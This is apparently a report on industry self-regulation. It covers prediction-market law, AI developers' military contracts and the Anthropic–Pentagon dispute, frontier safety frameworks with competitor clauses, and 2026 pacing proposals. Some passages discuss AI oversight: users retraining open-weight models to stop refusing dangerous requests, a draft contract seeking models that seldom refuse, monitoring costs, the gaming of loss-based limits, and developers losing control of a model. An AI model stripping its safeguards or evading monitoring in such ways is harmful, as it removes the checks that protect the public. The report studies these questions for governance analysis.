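Congress had not settled the matter, and the courts were interpreting a definition of "swap" that it wrote in 2010, before anyone sold football contracts on an exchange. The definition covers payments that depend on an event with economic consequences. Kalshi argues that a big game has such consequences, for broadcasters and hotels among others. The states object that on this reading almost any bet is a swap. In March a federal judge in Ohio agreed with the states that sports contracts are not swaps (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney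 General Bonta Joins Bipartisan Coalition Defending State Gambling Laws Against Kalshi*, 2026).

The states' objection is a problem for the CFTC because federal law generally forbids selling swaps to ordinary people outside an exchange. If a bet on a game is a swap, every licensed sportsbook is breaking that law. In October 2026 the agency excluded licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap and proposed adding event contracts to it (Tupikova, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*, 2026). The same wager would then be a swap on Kalshi and a bet at DraftKings' sportsbook, which suits companies that want to sell both.

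On 4 December the CFTC approved a final rule on event contracts. Its earlier regulation had barred contracts on gaming, war, terrorism, assassination and unlawful activity, which gave the states an obvious argument. According to Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, the new rule replaces blanket bans with a two-step public-interest test. Sieroty (2026), in *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*, reports that Kalshi lawyer William Havemann promptly argued that the rule made the Ninth Circuit's decision moot. His argument is strongest against any part of the decision that relied on the old regulation. It is weaker on the meaning of the statute, because federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws in 2024.

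Utah, which allows no gambling, tested the agency's authority more directly. In late October the CFTC sued to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, and a day later Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies. On 4 December, the day of the new rule, a federal judge refused to block Utah's enforcement while the case continued, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ's 'absurd' gamble to rescue billion-dollar firm craps out* (2026).

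DraftKings and FanDuel left the American Gaming Association to offer prediction markets, whose legality the Supreme Court may yet decide. If the states win, the two companies will lose the product and their reason for staying out of the association. If Kalshi wins, the casinos that stayed will have to decide whether to keep opposing a product that their competitors can offer nationwide.

### Whether customers lost protection

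The case against the exchanges starts with the protections they do not have to provide. Kalshi offers trading breaks, deposit caps and self-exclusion, but all are optional for the customer. Many states require sportsbooks to offer such tools and supervise how they use them. Kalshi also accepts customers aged 18 to 20, whom most sportsbooks must turn away. Delap said that a 19-year-old in trouble "doesn't care which federal agency regulates the platform." Michigan's regulator also objected to describing bets as investments, because this contradicts the advice that gambling is only for entertainment.

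Prediction-market companies reply that a federal agency regulates them and that they have added safeguards voluntarily. Keith Whyte, who used to run the NCPG, believes that prediction markets should have the same protections as online sportsbooks. He told Edelstein (2025), in *What DraftKings, FanDuel Exits From AGA Mean For Prediction Market RG*, that if anyone is to run them "it should be gambling companies", because they already have the tools. DraftKings' chief executive promised to bring those tools to prediction markets.

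Edelstein doubted how useful the tools are. The journalist, who normally bet 20 cents at a time, lost well over $200 at an online casino and received no message from the operator. That is one person's experience, but it is a reason not to assume that sportsbooks operate as the rules describe when comparing them with prediction markets.

The effect on customers' protection also depends on how they were betting before. In a state with legal betting, someone who moves from a sportsbook to Kalshi gives up safeguards that the state could enforce. In Texas the alternative was an illegal bookmaker or a foreign website with no safeguards, so a contract from DraftKings may well be an improvement for people who were already betting. For people who were not betting, the contract is a new risk. Nobody has published how many customers belong to each group, and Whyte said in November 2025 that there was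 "no real research yet". The clearest loss of protection is among 18- to 20-year-olds in states that had set the betting age at 21, because the exchanges accept them.

In the AGA's own survey, 85 per cent of respondents thought sports contracts were most like gambling and 6 per cent thought they were most like a financial instrument. This supports the association's view of what the product is, but it is not evidence about whether people lose more money on it. On 3 December 2026 the CFTC proposed strict rules on advertising to ordinary customers, which would give prediction markets a federal consumer protection that applies without customers having to switch it on.

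## AI and the military: shared limits without a shared body, 2018–2026

DraftKings and FanDuel resigned from their industry association when they moved into prediction markets. The companies that build the most capable AI models had no such association for military work. Several of them refused to let their technology direct weapons or carry out mass surveillance, but each had set its own limits and could drop them without the others' agreement. In 2025 and 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, became a large customer and asked them to drop those limits.

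### Google's pledge and OpenAI's ban

Google set limits on its AI work after staff protested against its role in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to which it had supplied AI for analysing drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the next month, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. On 7 June Google published its *AI Principles*, which ruled out designing or deploying weapons, anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help to do so, and many kinds of surveillance.

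The words "principal purpose" narrowed the pledge. General language models are not built mainly to injure people, so Google could arguably have sold one to the military without breaking the pledge.

OpenAI's rule was broader, banning "military and warfare" uses outright until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. Google followed in February 2025 by removing its list of forbidden applications. Two senior executives explained the change in Google's *Responsible AI*, citing a global competition for AI leadership and writing that "democracies should lead in AI development".

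Neither company had made a promise to a competitor, so neither broke one. When Lorillard dropped the cigarette code's limits, Meyner could at least ask the other eight companies to stay, but nobody in AI had that job.

### The contracts of July 2025

Five months after Google's revision, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each over two years with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to join officials in simulated crises and brief them on the risks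 of future models.

All four contracts mentioned refining models for "autonomous systems", among other uses. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that this cast doubt on the "firm red lines" that Anthropic and OpenAI later announced. Her criticism has some force, because the companies had already agreed to help with the general kind of work they wanted to limit. But an autonomous system can be a supply vehicle or a program that defends a network, so a company could sign such a contract and still refuse to build a weapon that chooses its own targets.

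### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. These details come from a later court opinion that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises.

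Anthropic gave different reasons for its two refusals. It said AI was not yet reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight, and that it had offered to help the department improve that reliability. It opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, whatever the state of the technology. Amodei accepted that the military makes its own operational decisions. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes the two exceptions as limits on "high-level usage areas" and lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the work Anthropic was proud to support.

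The department held that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes". The argument for this is partly democratic, because Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war and an elected president commands the armed forces, while Amodei was not elected. Some of the department's critics share this concern, including Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that she worried that companies were making decisions in warfare that belong to states. She did not conclude that the military should have an AI model without safeguards.

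The department also had a practical worry. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael thought this raised "material doubts" about whether the company might disable its software. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised concerns with the software firm Palantir about the 3 January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

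### What the Pentagon did

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). The department formally applied the label on 3 March under two laws. Three days later its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

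The formal letter was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei read it as covering only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department, which would leave most of Anthropic's business unaffected. Even so, Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The 180 days ran out on 2 September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him calling it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". In March, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept, US Central Command had used Claude to help identify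 targets in Iran. The department thus spent more than six months using a product it considered a security risk, which weakens its claim that the danger was urgent, though replacing software in the middle of a war takes time.

Michael said that users of Maven, now a Palantir system, preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. The Pentagon had changed Maven's AI suppliers after disputes with both Google and Anthropic.

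### What OpenAI agreed to

Late on 27 February, hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the company had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. He later called the deal "definitely rushed". Google and xAI soon made their own classified agreements.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, sets out three red lines: its technology may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions, such as scoring citizens. OpenAI described these limits as "generally shared by several other frontier labs" and said its contract had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's. On 2 March it announced stronger wording on surveillance.

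| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Two uses forbidden even if lawful | "All lawful purposes", subject to the limits below |
| Surveillance | No "mass surveillance of Americans" | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; from 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with data bought from companies |
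| Weapons | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |

The surveillance limits look similar after the amendment. The first version left open whether officials could use Claude's replacement to search personal information that data brokers sell lawfully. The amended version expressly forbids this, but it covers only deliberate surveillance, so it would still matter who decides what the department intended. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

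The limits on weapons differ more. OpenAI's clause applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not forbid the use. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the limit. The published wording supports this best for one directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date, but the phrase "law, regulation, or Department policy" has no date.

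OpenAI relies at least as much on engineering. Its models run only in data centres, under safety software that OpenAI controls, and cleared OpenAI staff work alongside the users. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the weapon itself. That is true of a drone that loses its radio link, but a drone that stays connected could in principle receive instructions from a model in a data centre. The safeguard would then depend on OpenAI's software and staff detecting and stopping that use.

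Outsiders cannot check how much the final contract preserves. One version the government gave The Intercept called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom turn down a request. A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the phrase. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with OpenAI. These denials are specific and consistent with each other, but neither side has published the final text, and the government blacked out the matching section of the version dated 27 February.

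Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that critics immediately asked why the Pentagon would accept from OpenAI what it had just refused from Anthropic. The table suggests that this was because Anthropic wanted to forbid some uses that the law might allow, whereas OpenAI mostly wrote existing law into the contract and kept technical control. The Pentagon could therefore say that it had accepted no private veto over lawful uses, and OpenAI could say that it had kept its limits.

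### What rivals and employees did

OpenAI took the contract but told the government not to punish Anthropic by labelling it a supply chain risk. It also asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle with Anthropic. That week, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to jointly refuse the department's demands. Both companies signed agreements with the department anyway. In 2018, by contrast, Google's staff had won a public pledge from the company.

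Relations between the two companies suffered too. Amodei apologised on 5 March for the tone of a leaked internal post, which he had written within hours of the announcements by Trump, Hegseth and OpenAI.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in March, and later that month Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures before her. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. She struck down Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the label under the first law, a procurement statute.

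The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear challenges under it. On 25 September that court upheld the label by two votes to one. The act covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said that it could not switch Claude off remotely. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever. He found no retaliation, because the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions on AI safety.

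Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

Her warning seems to apply to OpenAI. The majority treated Anthropic's power to change its model as part of the risk, and OpenAI claims the same power when it says it keeps full discretion over its safety software. The cases differ for now because OpenAI has accepted "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic had not. If OpenAI's software ever blocked a use the department considered lawful, OpenAI would be in much the same position as Anthropic.

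Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former US officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse argued that it would probably grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

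### Whether an industry body could have held the line

No industry body had a rule on either of the uses that Anthropic refused. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own safety non-profit, works on testing models and managing dangerous capabilities, not on members' contracts with customers. The closest thing to a joint commitment was a 2018 pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Its signatories, including Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, promised not to help develop or use lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge had no means of enforcement and did not cover surveillance.

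A stronger agreement would have raised antitrust problems, because it can be illegal for competitors to jointly refuse to serve a customer. The cigarette companies faced a similar problem in 1964 and asked the Justice Department beforehand whether it would prosecute them. To do the same, AI developers would have had to ask the government whose business they planned to refuse.

The agreement would also have needed every capable supplier to join. The Pentagon had four under contract, and if three had refused its terms, the fourth could have taken all the work. Under Michael's policy of using several models, no single company's refusal can leave the military without AI. He had a sensible reason, that the best model changes from month to month, but the policy also weakens any supplier that wants to set conditions.

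In the earlier cases the coalition, or a law behind it, imposed the cost of defecting. Here the customer also penalised the company that kept its limits. If P is that penalty and D is still the gain from defecting, the stay-or-leave condition becomes

D + P ≤ δV/(1−δ).

The 2025 contracts were worth at most $200 million each. Anthropic puts its losses from the label in the billions, which would make P at least ten times the value of the original contract. That estimate may be high, since Anthropic made it while suing, and the contract's ceiling understates D if the first contract leads to much larger ones. Still, the comparison suggests that a rival watching the dispute stood to lose more by refusing the Pentagon than it would gain from the contract itself.

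Anthropic refused anyway. It had no coalition to belong to, so its V consisted of things such as its reputation with customers and staff. Its managers may also simply have thought the two uses were wrong. The condition can include that belief only by counting it as part of V, which explains little.

Even a united industry might not have prevailed. An ordinary customer refused by every supplier must do without the product or make its own, but the government has other options. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) discusses another of its powers, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies for national defence.

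Two other routes were open in 2026. The department planned one, a working group of AI developers, cloud companies and its own officials, which OpenAI agreed to join. The group would give the companies a lawful place to discuss common limits, but the department, their customer, would convene it and could ignore its advice.

Amodei preferred legislation. In an interview on 28 February (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026), he called on Congress to set limits because the technology was outpacing the law. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose, so no developer could win a contract by offering looser terms. It would also meet the department's objection to private companies deciding which lawful uses to allow, since Congress would decide instead.

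## AI company safety commitments and the clauses that loosen them

The AI developers had no common rule for military work, but most of them had made a shared promise about dangerous models. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day). They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

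Each company promised to work out how its models could cause severe harm and to set thresholds above which it would consider such a risk intolerable. It would go on developing or deploying a model only if it judged that safeguards kept the risk below those thresholds, and it would not develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguard could do that. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework setting out its thresholds and safeguards before the next summit in February 2025.

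The promise contained no exception for what competitors might do. But each company set its own thresholds, tested its own models and decided for itself whether it had crossed them. No organisation existed to enforce the shared commitment.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a typical example. It tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI's own improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development. An internal safety group reviews the tests and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

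### What a rival's carelessness permits

A competitor clause lets a company loosen its own safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones. OpenAI added one in April 2025. The table compares OpenAI's clause with the provisions in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as of July 2026, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, and the 2025 versions of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*.

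| Company | Effect of a rival's conduct | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may lower the safeguards it requires if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones | It must confirm the facts, find no meaningful rise in overall risk, announce the change and stay "more protective than the other AI developer" |
| Google | Its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | A general reservation, with no list of conditions |
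| Anthropic | It promises to delay a highly capable model only if it is clearly ahead, or if all rivals with such models have strong safeguards | Its board must approve if comparison with rivals plays a major role in going ahead |
| Meta | It counts the dangers that its model would uniquely make possible, so what rivals already offer lowers the risk it counts | Meta makes the comparison itself |
| xAI | It sets numerical limits, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous requests, which do not move when a rival acts | xAI can rewrite the numbers |

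OpenAI's clause attracted the most attention. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had said it would not release a model above "medium risk" but could now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released one. Safety experts disagreed about the update, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it.

OpenAI's framework also allows the same result less visibly. When the safety group judges whether a release has sufficient safeguards, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient without anyone invoking the clause or making the required announcement. Meta's comparison has a similar effect, because Meta measures only the danger its own release adds and so never needs an exception.

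Anthropic's policy lists two situations in which the company must delay. Neither applies if several companies are close together in AI development and one of them is careless. Anthropic says it may still pause whenever it thinks it should.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, was stricter. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy set required safeguards for each level of capability. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

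On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy with a third version. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding level applies to AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model have a strong argument that even state-backed attackers could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, close monitoring of its own AI development and regular public reports. It wrote of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

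Anthropic gave a collective action problem as its reason, arguing that if one developer paused while others went on with weak safeguards, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen when it gave up the promise.

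In one respect the change was smaller than it looked. Anthropic could always revise its policy, and earlier versions had reserved the right to lower safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. But the pause had been the normal rule, and a rival's conduct had been the exception. Under the new policy, Anthropic must delay only when its rivals' position meets certain conditions. (The two uses that it refused the Pentagon that week came under its contracts, not this policy.)

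Anthropic's rewrite is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which had no exception for competitors. The company could reply that each signatory defines intolerable risk for itself and may consider rivals in doing so. That reply is consistent with the text, but almost any signatory could use it to excuse itself.

### A slide in three steps

Suppose that companies A, B and C sell similar models and that each has a competitor clause. All three filter out requests for help with biological weapons. With every filter working, the chance that someone uses one of the models in a serious attack is 0.3 per cent a year. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

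C then launches a research assistant for biologists without the filter, because the filter annoys legitimate customers. A loses customers, confirms that C has no filter, and reasons that removing its own would add little danger because attackers can already use C's product. It announces the change and removes the filter. B reasons the same way, with two unfiltered rivals to cite. A year later, after a scandal, C restores its filter.

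| Step | Companies without a filter | Risk per year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.3% | |
| C launches without a filter | C | 1.0% | +0.7 |
| A invokes its clause | C, A | 1.1% | +0.1 |
| B invokes its clause | C, A, B | 1.2% | +0.1 |
| C restores its filter | A, B | 1.1% | −0.1 |

A and B were each right that dropping their own filter added only 0.1 points to the risk. But if they had kept their filters, C's return would have brought the risk back to 0.3 per cent. C can now also cite A and B to invoke its own clause and drop its filter again.

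OpenAI's conditions would slow this slide. A and B would have to remain more protective than C, so they could weaken their filters but not remove them. The slide would then stop just above C's level of protection. But the conditions do not require A to restore its safeguards once C has restored its own.

### The case for the clauses

The best argument for competitor clauses is that one company's restraint may change only which company leads. If company A keeps an expensive safeguard and its customers move to company C, attackers can still use C's product, and C has more money and influence. The clauses might also discourage C from dropping the safeguard first, because C loses its advantage once the others follow. But this deterrent is weaker than the threat of a price war in a cartel. A price war leaves the company that cheated worse off, while C would end up level with its rivals and no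 longer paying for the safeguard.

A company's defence that a competitor already poses the same risk is stronger for some dangers than for others. When the danger comes from malicious users, the risks from different companies overlap, because an attacker needs only one unguarded model. When the danger is that a developer loses control of its own model, the risks add up. If two companies each run an independent 1 per cent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 per cent, so the second cannot excuse its risk by pointing to the first.

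Anthropic's account of its own influence also weakens the defence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practice spreads to others. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He is an executive describing his own company, but if he is right, a company that loosens its safeguards probably also influences its rivals, and calculations like A's leave that out.

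The conditions for loosening these commitments rely heavily on publicity. OpenAI must announce the change and share information to support its claim that it remains more protective. Anthropic must publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards, what benefits it expects from going ahead, and how it has pressed for regulation. It also needs approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors and has no financial stake in the company. These steps make a quiet retreat harder, but no outsider can refuse permission, whereas FINRA's staff can refuse a broker that wants to enter a new business.

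Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its competitor scenarios applies. A company under commercial pressure would then be judging a rival's unpublished safeguards, and would benefit from finding them weak.

### Whether companies kept earlier promises

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

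In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed scoring guide based on the eight promises that companies had made to the Biden administration from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The companies averaged 17 per cent on this promise, and 11 of them scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

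These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company may protect its model weights well but publish nothing about it, for security or other reasons. The low scores are therefore strong evidence that outsiders could not tell whether companies had kept their promises, but weak evidence that companies had broken them.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks that companies wrote after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Low-scoring frameworks omit or are vague about practices that the evaluators consider necessary, so a company could follow one perfectly and still neglect those practices.

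Evidence about whether companies follow their frameworks comes mostly from the companies. In its 2024 review, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, but it considered the risk minimal. It has since promised a yearly third-party review, which will check whether it followed its procedures, not whether its models were safe. Amodei says that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who could observe conduct that public documents leave out.

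### European and Californian law

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and stricter ones on those with the most capable models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a common text that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

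OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Like Twitter after it left the disinformation code, Meta is still bound by the law and must show by other means that it complies. The duties began in August 2025, and the act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

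Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law makes a voluntary promise enforceable until the company changes it. But a company that uses a competitor clause is arguably still following its framework, so the law would do more to publicise weaker commitments than to prevent them.

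In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company meets the European and Californian rules. The document leaves OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law, to the separate Preparedness Framework. The competitor clause is in the Preparedness Framework, so it can presumably loosen only what the law does not require.

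### Model weights and personal agents

One new product that tests the scope of these commitments is a model whose weights anyone can download. Filters on the developer's servers do not apply when the model runs on someone else's computer, and users can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI's framework covers this case well. Releasing an existing model's weights can require a new assessment, and the tests should account for users who retrain the model.

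Anthropic's recommendations refer to harm through a company's products or through theft of its weights. Read literally, they do not cover weights that a company publishes, but the sensible reading is that the same safety argument applies, because people could then get the weights without stealing them. Meta, which has released the weights of many models, said in its 2025 framework that it would not release a model in its high-risk category.

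The worked example also changes if C releases downloadable weights, because C cannot recall them. The last step of the slide never happens, and A and B can argue more convincingly that their filters no longer matter. Their argument weakens as newer models overtake the one C released.

The second product line is the personal agent, a program that browses the web, sends email and spends its user's money. OpenAI's framework covers an agent if it is a substantial advance in capability, but OpenAI would test it mainly for help with weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement. The framework addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent with 10 million users would have to lose $10,000 of each user's money to cause even $100 billion in damage. Anthropic's policy also covers only catastrophic risks and leaves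 other concerns to its usage rules.

A company could therefore launch an agent that wastes or gives away its customers' savings without breaking its safety framework or invoking a competitor clause. Lorillard had to leave the cigarette code to advertise the tar figures for its True cigarettes, but an AI developer would not have to leave any safety commitment to release an unreliable shopping agent. Its customers would have to rely on ordinary consumer and payments law.

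### The pacing proposals of late 2026

By the summer of 2026, companies had begun to slow down without waiting for one another. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the training stage that teaches a model to carry out tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

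OpenAI's April 2025 framework said the company expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. In August OpenAI still described the update as future work, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI applied stronger safeguards to Astra, but the model reached that level before the company updated the framework.

In the August announcement, OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used computing equal to about 20 per cent of that used by the activity it monitored. A rival would save that computing for as long as it went without the monitoring. In the stay-or-leave condition, a lasting saving like this lowers V.

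In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a shared measure for slowing down. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, identifies it as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Better models have lower perplexity. A model that gives the word that actually comes next an average probability of one in four (using the geometric mean) has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Engineers usually track the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

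Under the proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. It would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability.

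On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei also proposed legislation to require testing and regulate the pace of development.

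Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. But Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, probably in part because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the group argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China.

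The two measurements are compatible. A delay can be expensive for one company and still change little for the world, as Anthropic argued in February when it gave up its promise to pause. Its policy did not require the November delay, and no rival had to match it. The delay shows that a company can hold back to some extent on its own, but six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause in the 2023 policy.

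Anthropic welcomed the idea of a shared measure but objected to basing a limit on loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and called loss an excellent research tool. But loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes the finished model capable. Kaplan also argued that companies could easily game the measure and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A company close to the limit could spend its next computing budget on reinforcement learning and improve its model without changing its loss.

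The filter on Barclay cigarettes defeated the FTC's smoking machine in a similar way, but regulators could buy a packet and test it. OpenAI and Anthropic calculated their own loss figures from models and test data that outsiders cannot inspect, so a common limit would need someone with access to both companies to check the numbers.

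## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

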